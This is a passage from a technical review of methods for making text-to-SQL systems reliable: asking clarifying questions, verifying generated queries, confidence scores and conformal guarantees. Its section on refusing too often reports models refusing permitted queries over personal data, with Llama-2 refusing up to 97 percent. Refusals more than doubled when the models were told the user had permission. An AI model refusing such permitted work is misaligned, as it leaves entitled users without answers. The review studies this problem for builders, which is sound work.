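None of QueryProof's 24 answers to answerable questions was wrong. All 13 of its false answers were to questions that called for a clarification or an abstention, so its overall false success rate depends heavily on how common those questions are. They made up 32 of the 80 test questions. If they made up 10 percent of a company's questions and the same rates held, QueryProof would give about 54 right answers and 4 false ones per 100 questions, a false success rate of 7 percent.

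QueryProof and the larger model each answered 16 of the 32 standard questions correctly. QueryProof also answered all 8 questions about changed columns correctly and abstained on 7 of the 16 unanswerable ones, while the larger model got none of either group right.

**How far to trust the result.** Lee reports several problems that weaken the comparison:

- *The larger model had less help.* It received none of the definitions, rules or checks, so the test can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the information. One other baseline helps a little. The 7-billion-parameter model, when it could look up the definitions as text, gave false answers 81 percent of the time, crashed queries included.
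- *Test content leaked into development.* Lee found five phrases in QueryProof's list of synonyms that matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and appeared in no development or validation question. Lee removed them before the test, but earlier design choices may still reflect knowledge of the test.
- *One person wrote and labelled everything.* Lee judged 50 questions again after a delay and agreed with the first label on 46, which shows consistency but not that anyone else would agree.
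- *The questions come from only ten templates.* QueryProof gave the required response to 54 percent of the questions and the larger model to 30 percent. If each question counts as independent, the 95 percent interval for this gap of 24 points runs from 11 to 38. Resampling whole families of questions stretches it from −13 to 56, so it includes zero.

The ambiguous test questions all used concepts that nobody had defined, and QueryProof asked a suitable question in only 4 of 16 cases. None of them involved two defined measures, the case the rules handle most directly, so the test gives no evidence on whether QueryProof would stop to ask about "revenue".

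Lee also tried to predict which of the answers that passed the checks were still wrong. Lee's first formula, weighted by hand, gave nearly every answer the same score because the checks had already removed most of the variation. Lee replaced it with a statistical model that used the length of the query and the number of joins, repairs and problems found. On the test answers, the new model was worse than the formula both at ranking answers and at estimating their chance of being right. Lee had fitted it only on answers to answerable questions, so its training data included no examples of the kind of error that made up all 13 false answers.

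QueryProof used this score to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to the larger model. It gave 24 right and 13 wrong answers with that step, compared with 26 and 15 without it. Lee calls the step a failure because the number of correct responses fell from 45 to 43. But if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, giving two fewer of each is an improvement. With so few answers, the difference may also be due to chance.

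### What to ask the user

Some ambiguities, such as "recent" or "top", are visible in the question, while others appear only when the model has to write SQL. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026), a workshop paper from the VLDB database conference, compares two ways to find them. In one, the model reads the question and lists everything unclear. In the other, it writes ten different queries for the question, and a second call looks for choices that differ between them.

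In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that gives a vehicle's completion status from its distances. When the model read the question, it asked what form the result should take. When it compared queries, it asked what should happen if the total distance is zero, because some queries guarded against dividing by zero and others didn't.

Liu and Erdelt used 300 tasks from BIRD-INTERACT with 1,550 known ambiguities. They first counted how many of these the model's questions addressed. Then they gave the questions to an agent that could put only about three of them to a simulated user, and counted how many tasks it solved:

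| Model | Ambiguities found by reading | Found by both methods | Tasks solved without the list | With questions from reading | With questions from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62% | 70% | 16% | 26% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63% | 72% | 23% | 30% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57% | 66% | 28% | 31% | 32% |

Using both methods takes three model calls instead of one and finds more ambiguities, particularly about joins and missing values. But nearly all the gain in solved tasks came from reading the question, and for Qwen the gain was small enough to be chance. Together, the two methods produced about ten questions per task, far more than the agent could ask, and the benchmark classifies most of the additional ones as minor. Such questions can still matter in business data, where the choice of join can determine whether an average includes customers without orders. A system that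 can ask only two or three questions needs to start with those that affect the reported number.

Fixed choices make a question quicker to answer, but the right choice may be missing. *AmbiSQL* (2025) adds "Abstain" and "Others" to every multiple-choice question it asks. It also stores the user's replies as preferences and updates them when a later reply conflicts.

In ABISS, Sullutrone and colleagues found that models often wrote the wrong SQL even after the simulated user had resolved the ambiguity. Accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed low even when the researchers told the models which kind of ambiguity to look for.

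### When to ask

A clarifying question takes the user's time, so a system should ask one only if the reply could change the answer. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) check this with two calls to the model. The first proposes the most likely reading of the request, and the second must find a different one. The system turns both readings into SQL, runs the queries and asks the user only if the results differ.

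One example is the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas." The result has two rows if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. The system describes both readings, lists the number of results for each, and prompts the user to choose the one they meant.

On 440 questions from AMBROSIA, this method scored an F1 of 0.68 at finding the valid readings when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the schema. The same model scored 0.55 when simply told to write several interpretations. The method could still lead to needless clarifying questions, because in a version where the model was also given the data, it produced more distinct results than the answer key allows on a third of the questions.

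Showing the results helps a user who doesn't understand the difference in wording, but it creates a risk that Yin and colleagues don't test. A manager who sees that revenue is $150 under one definition and $100 under another may choose the number they prefer. For measures that affect someone's bonus or a published report, it would be safer to describe the definitions and leave out the totals until the manager has chosen one.

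Comparing results on today's data can also miss an ambiguity that matters later, as with the pending order whose amount nobody had entered. AskWise, by Liang and colleagues, also runs the queries on plausible corrections of the data, and asks about a choice only if that choice alone can change the answer. In 120 sales tasks, asking at the first sign that a choice mattered, instead of working out which question would be most informative, added only one question per 40 tasks and needed slightly fewer query runs. Today's data may be enough for a figure the manager needs once, but the wider check is worth running for a monthly query, because the two readings have many chances to give different answers.

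### Refusing too often

Every method in this section can also refuse answerable questions. QueryProof declined 12 of the 40 answerable test questions and asked needlessly about another 4, so 40 percent of them did not get an immediate answer. The mild warning in *PremiseSQL* stopped models from writing SQL for about 10 percent of the original questions. Some of those refusals may have been justified, since benchmark questions are sometimes ambiguous.

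Safety training also causes needless refusals. If a hospital clerk asks for the email addresses of patients who missed an appointment, the model might refuse because the schema contains names and addresses, even though the clerk has permission to see them. In *Text-to-Refused-SQL*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025) measured this using 319 health databases with added fictitious personal details. They wrote 15 questions for each database, some about personal data and some not, and put them to seven models.

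Refusal rates varied widely between models. Llama-2 refused up to 97 percent of the questions when its prompt included ethical guidelines, and 58 percent even of those that didn't involve personal data. Llama-3 reached 18 percent and Llama-3.1 9 percent on questions about personal data when the prompt contained no sample rows. Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini stayed below 1 percent in every setting. All seven models are old now, so the figures show that the problem can occur but not how common it is in current models.

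The counting method also makes the refusal rates higher than a user would see. The researchers asked each question five times and counted it as refused if any of the five replies was a refusal. Llama-3's 18 percent could therefore mean that as few as 3.6 percent of its replies were refusals.

Telling the models that they had permission to use the data more than doubled the refusal rate in almost all settings, and Llama-3's rate reached 40 percent in one of them. The researchers suspect that the models treated the statement as an attempt to get around their safety rules. A builder should therefore enforce permissions in the database, which can block forbidden rows whatever query the model writes. Before choosing a model, the builder should also test it on permitted questions about sensitive columns.

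## Checking the generated SQL before showing its result

A clear, answerable question can still lead to a wrong query. The system has one more chance to catch the error, after the model writes the SQL and before the user sees the result. A new question has no gold query to compare against, so the check has to use the question, the schema and the generated query itself.

### Whether the query runs

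The weakest check is whether the database accepts the query. If it doesn't, the system sends the error message back to the model for another try. In the Chicago crime study, Rao and colleagues compared a simple system without this repair loop to a fuller one with it. Each system answered 96 questions five times under four prompts.

In the fuller system, 160 first attempts failed, and the model repaired all of them within three attempts. Of the failures, 146 came from a one-sentence prompt that didn't mention that the database's upper-case column names need quotation marks. "Repaired" means only that the query ran, and Rao and colleagues don't report how many of the 160 returned the right result.

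The published rates give these averages per run of 96 questions:

| Prompt | System | Right | Wrong result | Error or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Simple | 59.6 | 4.8 | 31.6 |
| One sentence | With repair loop | 81.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Detailed (average of three) | Simple | 88.5 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Detailed (average of three) | With repair loop | 83.3 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

With the one-sentence prompt, the fuller system gave 22 more right answers and 1.6 more wrong ones, which is an improvement unless one wrong answer does more harm than about 14 right ones do good. With the detailed prompts, there was little to repair. Across all the prompts, both systems returned four to six wrong results per run. For example, one query reported 23 districts with no homicides where the reference query found 4. The loop removes explicit failures, but it misses silent ones like these because it responds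 only to error messages and these queries produced none.

A repair loop can even create a silent failure. If the shop's manager asks for profit and the database rejects `SUM(profit)`, a model told to fix the missing-column error may switch to `total` and report revenue as profit. The retry prompt should therefore let the model decline to answer.

The eight refusals per run came from the fuller system's other addition, the keyword rule for rejecting irrelevant questions. It rejected "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" because its list of action phrases includes "how many" and "top" but not "which" or "highest". With the detailed prompts, the fuller system gave about five fewer right answers per run than the simple one and 1.4 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore better only if one wrong answer does more harm than about 3.7 right answers do good. Rao and colleagues never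 tested the loop without the keyword rule, so nobody can separate the two effects exactly.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* found that, for 800 BIRD questions, checking whether a query ran and returned rows was no better than chance at telling right queries from wrong ones. Having GPT-4o-mini reread and revise each of its queries once didn't help much either, raising accuracy from 45.1 to 46.8 percent.

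### Three ways to check the meaning

A verifier assesses whether the query answers the question. Alrashed and colleagues at Google compared three designs. All three use Gemini 2.5 Pro in a fresh conversation that excludes the reasoning that produced the query. The shop's double-counting query, which joins orders to their lines and returns $350 instead of $150, shows how each one works.

The first is direct critique, the method used in TrustSQL. The model receives the question, the schema and the SQL, and classifies the query as correct or incorrect. To catch the double counting, it has to recognize that an order can have several lines and that the join therefore repeats the order's total. It can easily miss this because the query sums `orders.total`, which is the right column.

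The second design translates the SQL back into a question. In one call, the model receives the query and the schema, but not the manager's question, and writes the question that the query seems to answer. In another call, it compares the two questions and scores their similarity from 1 to 5, and the system rejects the query if the score is below 4. A careful translation of the shop's query would be "What do the order totals add up to, counting each order once per line?", which differs from what the manager asked. But if the model overlooked the repeated counting and wrote "What is the total value of all orders?", the system would not catch the error.

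The third check runs the query on invented data. The model reads the question and the schema, then makes up a tiny database and the answer that a correct query should return. In the strictest version, it chooses the answer first and then writes rows to fit. The system runs the candidate query on those rows and rejects it if the result differs from the expected answer. If the model invents a $100 order with three lines and a $50 order with one, the expected answer is 150, but the faulty query returns 350 because it counts the $100 order three times. If every invented order has one line, the same query returns 150 and passes.

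This design relies on the model working out the expected answer correctly. *DPC* (2026), a method for choosing between two candidate queries, has the model write a Python program that computes the answer from the invented data. The reasoning is that models have seen more Python than SQL in training and that Python sets out the calculation step by step. A model that misunderstands the question can still make the same mistake in both languages.

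### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier can accept a wrong query, which reaches the user as a silent failure, or reject a correct one, which causes a needless refusal. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct queries that it rejects.

To measure both, Alrashed and colleagues took questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on databases from the data-science site Kaggle. They labelled each gold query as correct. They also had a strong text-to-SQL system write a query for each question, and labelled it correct if its result matched the gold query's and wrong otherwise. The wrong queries are therefore plausible mistakes from a real system, which are harder to spot than random errors.

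| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Model calls | Seconds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 1 | 8 | 1,300 |
| Translation back | 65.8% | 15.8% | 2 | 41 | 9,800 |
| Invented data | 59.5% | 16.9% | 2 | 51 | 16,900 |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% | 5 | about 100 | 28,100 |

(The last row's time and tokens are sums. Running the three at once would cut the wait to about 51 seconds.)

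Direct critique, the most common check and the one that takes the least compute, accepted more than three quarters of the wrong queries. Requiring all three verifiers to accept a query blocked 64 percent of the wrong queries but also a third of the correct ones. Adding worked examples to the prompts used more tokens and made the verifiers accept more queries. With examples, the false acceptance rate for back-translation rose to 71.5 percent, and its false rejection rate fell to 12.7 percent.

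The invented data exposed 66 percent of the wrong queries on the hardest BIRD questions, but only 26 percent on the hardest Spider questions. When the researchers read a sample of 40 decisions, the errors that went undetected were mostly missing output columns and filters that were too loose, such as an `OR` where the question called for an `AND`. Some of the rejected queries were correct but used a different method from the gold query, such as `MAX` instead of sorting the rows and taking the first.

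### Whether the checks are worth it

Without any check, the text-to-SQL system in the study answers 73 of 100 questions correctly and 27 wrongly. The published coverage and selective accuracy give these totals with each verifier, scored with the penalty c for a wrong answer (the scores use unrounded values):

| Check | Right | Wrong | Withheld | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
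| None | 73 | 27 | 0 | 46 | 19 | −197 |
| Direct critique | 68 | 21 | 11 | 47 | 26 | −143 |
| Translation back | 63 | 19 | 18 | 44 | 25 | −128 |
| Invented data | 57 | 15 | 28 | 43 | 28 | −91 |
| All three | 49 | 10 | 41 | 39 | 29 | −51 |

Using all three verifiers withholds 17 wrong answers and 24 right ones. This is better than no check only if a wrong answer does more than 24/17, or about 1.4, times as much harm as a right answer does good. More than half of the 41 withheld answers were right, so users who know the data may soon stop believing the refusals.

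Among the options in the table, running no check scores best when c is below about 0.8. Direct critique scores best from about 0.8 to about 1.7, and using all three verifiers scores best from 1.7 to 4.9. Above 4.9, a system that never answers would score higher than any of them. At c = 10, the three verifiers cut the harm by about three quarters, but the system still does more harm than good. Passing these checks is not enough to make an answer about payroll or drug doses safe to show.

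### When the verifier is right and the answer key is wrong

The table treats the gold queries as correct, and many of them aren't. The verifier that uses invented data rejected 1,067 gold queries. Alrashed and colleagues read 90 of these, 15 from each of six groups defined by the benchmark and by whether the verifier had also rejected the generated query for the same question:

| Verifier's decision | Gold queries | Read | Faulty | Estimated faulty in group |
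|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected gold, accepted generated | 358 | 45 | 43 | 345 |
| Rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 | 329 |
| Total | 1,067 | 90 | 63 | 674 |

In one example, the question is about acres burned in North Carolina, but the gold query filters for "NY". In another, the gold query counts the cities in a Virginia county without removing duplicates. It returns the right number for the county in the question, but for nearby Loudoun County it would count 36 cities instead of 16. Ambiguous questions account for 19 of the 90 cases, so not every "faulty" case has a mistake in its gold query.

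The abstract's claim that flawed benchmark labels account for over two thirds of "generator failures" is stronger than the table supports. The sample's figure is 63 of 90, or 70 percent, but the first group makes up half of the sample and only a third of the rejected gold queries. Correcting for this gives an estimate of 674 of 1,067, or 63 percent, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 34 to 85 percent. The percentage also describes gold queries that one verifier rejected, not the generator's failures, which the researchers didn't sample directly.

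There is good independent evidence that faulty gold queries are common. The audit implies that at least 23 percent of BIRD's development questions have a fault, counting only those whose gold query the verifier rejected. Jin and colleagues looked for faults throughout a subset of BIRD and found them in 53 percent of it. *SpotIt* (2025), which uses formal proof methods to compare generated and gold queries, also exposed wrong gold queries and ambiguous questions. It can't check a live answer, though, because it needs a gold query.

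After allowing for the faulty gold queries, Alrashed and colleagues lower their estimate of the third verifier's false acceptance rate from 59.5 percent to about 41 percent (99 percent interval, 33 to 50) and of its false rejection rate from 16.9 percent to about 4 percent (2 to 9). The false rejection estimate looks a little low. By the audit's figures, about 393 of the rejected gold queries were sound, which is nearly 7 percent of the roughly 5,900 correct queries in the test.

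Either figure makes this check much more attractive. If the rates applied to a system that is right on 73 of 100 questions, the check would avoid about 16 wrong answers and lose between three and five right ones. The check would be worth adding whenever one wrong answer cancels more than about a third of a right one. At c = 10, the score would still be about −40. These corrected rates rest on 90 queries that the team that designed the verifier read, so a company should measure both rates on its own queries before relying on them.

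### Rewording the question and checking for keywords

Another way to check a query without knowing the right answer is to change the question and see whether the result changes as it should. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and π − x. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies 17 such rules. Changing "highest" to "maximum" should not change the result, but changing it to "lowest" should. The first eight rules check the model's choice of tables and columns, and the other nine check the finished query.

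The method takes about twelve model calls per question, or half that if it stops early when the first few checks agree. On four models that are now old, it caught 82 to 98 percent of the queries the researchers counted as hallucinations, and 55 to 72 percent of the queries it flagged were in that group. These rates, which look far better than Google's, measure a narrower set of errors. The published figures imply that hallucinations made up only about 3 to 11 percent of the BIRD examples, while models of that period got around half of BIRD's questions wrong. The researchers must therefore have left many wrong queries out of their count.

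A consistent mistake would pass many of these rules. If the model joins the order lines when the manager asks "What do our orders come to in total?", it will probably do the same for "Tell me what our orders come to in total", and both queries will return the same wrong total of $350.

Another check, which takes much less computation, is whether the SQL includes what the question's wording calls for. In *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026), the model first runs up to five small queries to see how the data look, and may learn that the table stores "California" as "CA". After it writes the main query, a program checks the query against ten kinds of rule. For example, "top 3" requires a limit of three rows, "how many" requires a count, and "total" requires a sum. If something is missing, the model gets a list of the faults and tries again.

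| Version, with GPT-4o on BIRD | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 65.1% |
| Without the small exploratory queries | 62.1% |
| Without checks and repairs | 61.8% |
| With a model checking in place of the rules | 59.1% |

The rules rarely raise false alarms, since 99.4 percent of BIRD's gold queries pass them. When a language model did the checking instead, accuracy was lower than with no checks. Tian and Zhang don't say why, but a likely reason is that false alarms led the model to rewrite queries that were already right. If so, that is a reason to withhold the answer or send the question to a person when a fallible verifier flags a query, instead of having the model try again.

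The rules catch only omissions. The manager's question contains the word "total", so the program requires a sum, and the double-counting query passes because it has one. Adding more rules would help only a little. When Tian and Zhang took the list of requirements from the gold queries, the system fixed 15.7 percent of its remaining failures. Fixing the others requires knowledge of the data or the business, or a better reading of the question.

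### Errors that the generator and the verifier share

A verifier is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the query. Alrashed and colleagues therefore start a fresh conversation, so that the earlier reasoning doesn't influence the verifier, but this gives the verifier no new information. Suppose the shop leaves cancelled orders out of revenue and nobody has written this down. The model includes a cancelled order and reports $150 instead of $100. All three verifiers accept the query, because direct critique finds no error, the translated question matches the manager's, and the expected answer for the invented data also includes cancelled orders.

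Using stronger models may not stop a verifier from sharing the mistakes of the model that wrote the SQL. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. This suggests choosing a verifier from a different company than the model that wrote the SQL.

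The evidence is mixed on whether using a judge from a different provider makes the check more independent. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same queries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every right query ranks above every wrong one, they reached 0.77 and 0.78 separately and 0.82 together. The ratings they gave the queries had a correlation of only 0.43, although part of the difference may come from how each model expressed its judgment. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. That study asked models which of two replies was better, a question with a less definite answer than whether a query is correct, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for SQL, but it does show that using a second provider doesn't guarantee an independent check.

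A builder can measure how often two verifiers miss the same errors by running both on a set of queries known to be wrong. If one accepts 40 percent of the queries and the other accepts 50 percent, both would accept about 20 percent if their errors were independent. If both accept 38 percent, the second verifier catches almost nothing that the first one missed.

In Google's results, translation back and invented data together accepted 40 percent of the wrong queries, close to the 39 percent expected if their errors were independent. Translation back and direct critique together accepted 60 percent, compared with an expected 51. Translation back and direct critique both rely on reading the SQL, while the invented data check runs it, so running the query seems to add more than reading it a second time. The published rates for combinations aren't fully consistent with each other, so a gap of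 a few points means little. The study measures the verifiers' overlap with each other but not with the generator.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* also reports that GPT-4o-mini was worse at judging queries from GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, than at judging its own (0.68 against 0.72), so a weaker verifier may miss a better generator's subtler errors. In the same paper, adding the schema to the question and the SQL didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's judgments, but adding BIRD's written hints raised its score from 0.69 to 0.72. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the verifier should also receive the business definitions. A verifier told that the shop excludes cancelled orders might catch the wrong $150 answer, whichever company made the model.

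### Checking the written answer

Even after a query passes every check, the model can miscopy the result when it writes the reply. Rao and colleagues looked at 849 answers to questions whose result was a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399, or 47 percent, repeated the number exactly. About one in five answers did in the earlier runs and all did in the later runs, although the researchers hadn't changed their code. They suspect the company that hosted the model changed something, but couldn't confirm it.

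Rao and colleagues propose a simple program that checks whether every number in the reply appears in the query's result. The check must allow for rounding, and it won't detect a correct number with the wrong label. When the result is a single number, the system can instead use ordinary code to insert it into the sentence. This adds almost no overhead and would have prevented all the copying errors in those 849 answers.

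## Using confidence scores to withhold doubtful answers

A confidence score gives each answer a number, and the system withholds any answer that scores below a cut-off. The owner can set a high cut-off for questions about payroll and a low one for questions about website visits. A verifier that only accepts or rejects queries treats both kinds of question the same way.

### Where the number comes from

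The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, from 0 to 100, along with the SQL. Models tend to give nearly every query a high score. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, GPT-4o-mini rated its confidence at 0.9 or more for 99 percent of the queries it had revised, but 47 percent of them were right.

A confidence score can also come from agreement between repeated answers. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and runs every query. If four of five queries return $150 and one returns $350, the $150 answer scores 0.8. Generating five queries uses about five times as many tokens as generating one.

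The third source is the probability that the model gives each token as it writes the query. A confidence score has to combine these probabilities into one number. Multiplying them penalises long queries, since 50 tokens at 0.98 each give only 0.36. Averaging them hides a single doubtful column name, since 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.40 still average 0.98. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, therefore score a query by its most uncertain token.

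A low probability can also be harmless, as when a model splits its probability between `!=` and `<>`, which mean the same thing in SQL. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) add up the probabilities of such equivalents, ignore formatting, and focus on table names, joins and conditions. This was the best method they tried on Spider and BIRD. Among methods that don't need token probabilities, which some providers don't supply, measuring agreement between query results worked best.

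Neither agreement nor token probability is a strong predictor of correctness. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* puts the best form of agreement at 0.68 and token probability at 0.67, both below a good language-model judge. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, report 0.72 to 0.75 for agreement when using a newer model, GPT-5.1, but much of that advantage comes from more lenient marking. When an answer had to match the gold result exactly, agreement reached only 0.65 to 0.69.

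### Calibration and the choice of a cut-off

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers with that score that are right, so about 80 percent of answers scored 0.8 should be right. Raw scores are rarely calibrated. The usual fix is to use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Somov and Tutubalina tried an S-shaped curve (Platt calibration) and a rising step function (isotonic regression). They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For one model, T5-3B, both methods lowered the Brier score from 0.17 to about 0.11.

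Neither curve can move a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. Calibration lets us read a score as a probability, but it doesn't make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A builder can pick a cut-off without any curve, by counting. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer BIRD's development questions five times each. These are the counts for the 1,424 answers with a clear label:

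| Queries that agree with the answer shown | Score | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 of 5 | 0.8 or 1 | 970 | 107 | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 95 | 35 | 73% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.4 or less | 110 | 107 | 51% |

The score is not calibrated, since answers scored 0.6 were right 73 percent of the time. But each row shows how often such answers are right, and a row is worth showing if that share is above c/(1 + c), the bound for a penalty of c. The totals for each possible rule are:

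| Rule | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 926 | 677 | −70 | −1,315 |
| Answer if at least 3 agree | 923 | 781 | 355 | −355 |
| Answer if at least 4 agree | 863 | 756 | 435 | −100 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule is the best choice for one of these penalties. Above c = 9.1, even answers that at least four queries agree on do more harm than good, so agreement alone can't make this system safe for payroll.

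A cut-off looks slightly better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones, so the builder should choose it on one half of the labelled questions and test it on the other. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* did this with a target of at most 30 percent wrong among the answers given. Using a score that combined several signals, including two judges, the system answered 27 percent of the questions in the second half, and 24 percent of those answers were wrong. No cut-off based on agreement alone met the target. The model was weak, with only 45 percent of its queries right.

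A confidence score designed by intuition can do worse than simply counting how many queries agree. Venkat and Anjali audited the score used in their own company's product, which combines several checks. On the same BIRD answers, the combined score withheld 558 right answers and 134 wrong ones. A rule that withheld answers on which two or fewer queries agreed blocked 110 right answers and 107 wrong ones. Most of the combined score's poor performance came from lowering it whenever the reply contained an unsupported claim, even in the commentary around a correct number.

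A language model supplied the labels for these counts, and people checked none of them. The study's only human check covered ten Spider answers. A second version of the labelling program raised the measured accuracy of one set of answers by ten points, so a company should have people label its own answers.

### The same score on unfamiliar questions

Somov and Tutubalina tested their most-uncertain-token score under several conditions. One test used hospital questions similar to the training data, with some unanswerable ones mixed in. Another used databases that the model had never seen, and a third used longer queries than any in training. Their published rates give roughly these results per 100 questions for T5-3B:

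| Test | Right, shown | Right, withheld | Wrong, shown | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital questions | 63 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| New databases | 27 | 44 | 5 | 24 |
| Longer queries | 11 | 17 | 11 | 61 |

Before filtering, the model answered 71 percent of the questions correctly in each of the first two tests. The filter then withheld 9 right answers in the hospital test and 44 in the test on new databases. In the hospital, the filter is worth using if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. On new databases, it is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With longer queries, half of the answers the filter let through were still wrong.

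The models are old, but the pattern still matters to anyone who uses a confidence score tuned on someone else's data. The unanswerable questions probably also contributed to the hospital result, because the score was better at detecting irrelevant questions than at detecting wrong queries written for sensible questions.

### Conformal prediction, from the beginning

Conformal prediction turns a set of past cases into a promise about the next one. Suppose a classifier watches a model pick tables for a query and estimates the probability that the latest pick is a mistake. The builder takes nine past picks, already marked as fine or mistaken. For each, the builder records the classifier's miss, which is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct verdict. In order, the misses are:

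0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60

Suppose the model makes a tenth pick. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. There is therefore a 90 percent chance that its miss is at most 0.60, the largest of the first nine, and so that the classifier gives the correct verdict a probability of at least 0.40.

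The system keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 40 percent. If the classifier gives "fine" 97 percent, only "fine" remains and the model continues. If it gives "fine" 55 percent and "mistake" 45 percent, both remain, and the system stops because a mistake hasn't been ruled out.

In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the miss in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but a poor classifier will usually fail to rule out either verdict. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that old and new cases could be swapped without changing the probabilities. A new table or a new group of users can break this assumption.

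### Stopping while the model picks tables and columns

In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this method before the system writes any SQL. A 7-billion-parameter model is trained to list the tables and columns that a question needs. Its token probabilities were close to 1 for both right and wrong choices, so the researchers instead trained small classifiers on the model's activations to detect the first token at which the list goes wrong. Five classifiers vote, and if the vote indicates a mistake, the system stops. It can then refuse to answer, ask a second model whether the table is relevant, or ask a person.

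Each classifier keeps the correct verdict at least 90 percent of the time, and combining them weakens the promise to 80 percent. This is an average over all tokens, most of which are right. A detector that never raised an alarm could also meet it if fewer than one token in five were a mistake. The measured results are therefore more informative than the guarantee. On BIRD, they were:

| Response to a suspected mistake | Questions on which the system stopped | Stopped needlessly | Table lists right, where it gave one |
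|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 12.8% | 98.9% |
| Ask a second model | 13.1% | 2.2% | 90.8% |
| Ask a person (tables and columns) | 32.6% | 13.7% | 96.9% |

Refusing removes nearly all the wrong table lists, but it also removes about two right ones for every three wrong ones. Even a right list doesn't guarantee a right answer. With a person's help, only about 65 percent of the final queries returned the right result, compared with 66 percent when the model received a perfect list. Most of the remaining third would look like any other answer, so the 98.9 percent figure doesn't measure the accuracy of what the user sees.

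People asked for help need to know the tables but not SQL. In a study with 20 students, the lists of tables were 96.2 percent accurate with help from beginners and 98.3 percent with help from those who knew SQL. Chen and colleagues assume that test questions resemble the training questions, and leave changes in the data to other work.

### A guarantee about the final answer

The same reasoning can limit wrong answers directly. The builder runs the system on n labelled questions and picks the lowest cut-off at which

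(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 questions and a limit of 10 percent, the cut-off may let through up to nine wrong answers. It guarantees that, on average, at most 10 percent of all new questions will get a wrong answer, with refusals counted as harmless. Because that percentage includes refused questions, a system that answers only half of its questions can be wrong in as many as 20 percent of the answers it gives.

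*Certified Against Which Oracle?* tested this rule with a limit of 10 percent, using agreement among 50 queries as the score. The two models that experts later checked gave wrong answers to 9.9 and 9.8 percent of the questions, according to the labels used to set the cut-off. Two SQL experts, who saw neither the scores nor the gold queries, judged the rates to be 20.0 and 17.2 percent.

The method worked mathematically, but many of the labels were wrong because they were based on matching gold results on a single database. Comparing results on many databases didn't reliably help: it gave 13.0 percent for the first model, still far too low, and 20.3 percent for the second, too high. A company that wants such a guarantee has to pay for careful labeling first.

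### Wrong answers with high scores

Agreement shows that the model interprets a question the same way each time, so the score is also high when the model repeats the same mistake. In Venkat and Anjali's tests, at least four of the five queries agreed on 107 of the 249 wrong answers on BIRD and 40 of the 73 on Spider. They give the example of an organisation that asks how many of its sites in one state hold a certain chemical. Every query returns 2 because it counts only the rows whose location column names the state. The true count is 213, but staff stopped filling in that column years ago and now put the state in the site's code.

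A different model can sometimes expose this, though more samples from the same model won't. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once. Where its result differed from GPT-5.1's, GPT-5.1 was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent overall. Adding disagreement between the models as a signal raised the ranking score from 0.75 to 0.80, and some of the gain remained under strict marking. But neither model can infer an unwritten convention like the one about site codes.

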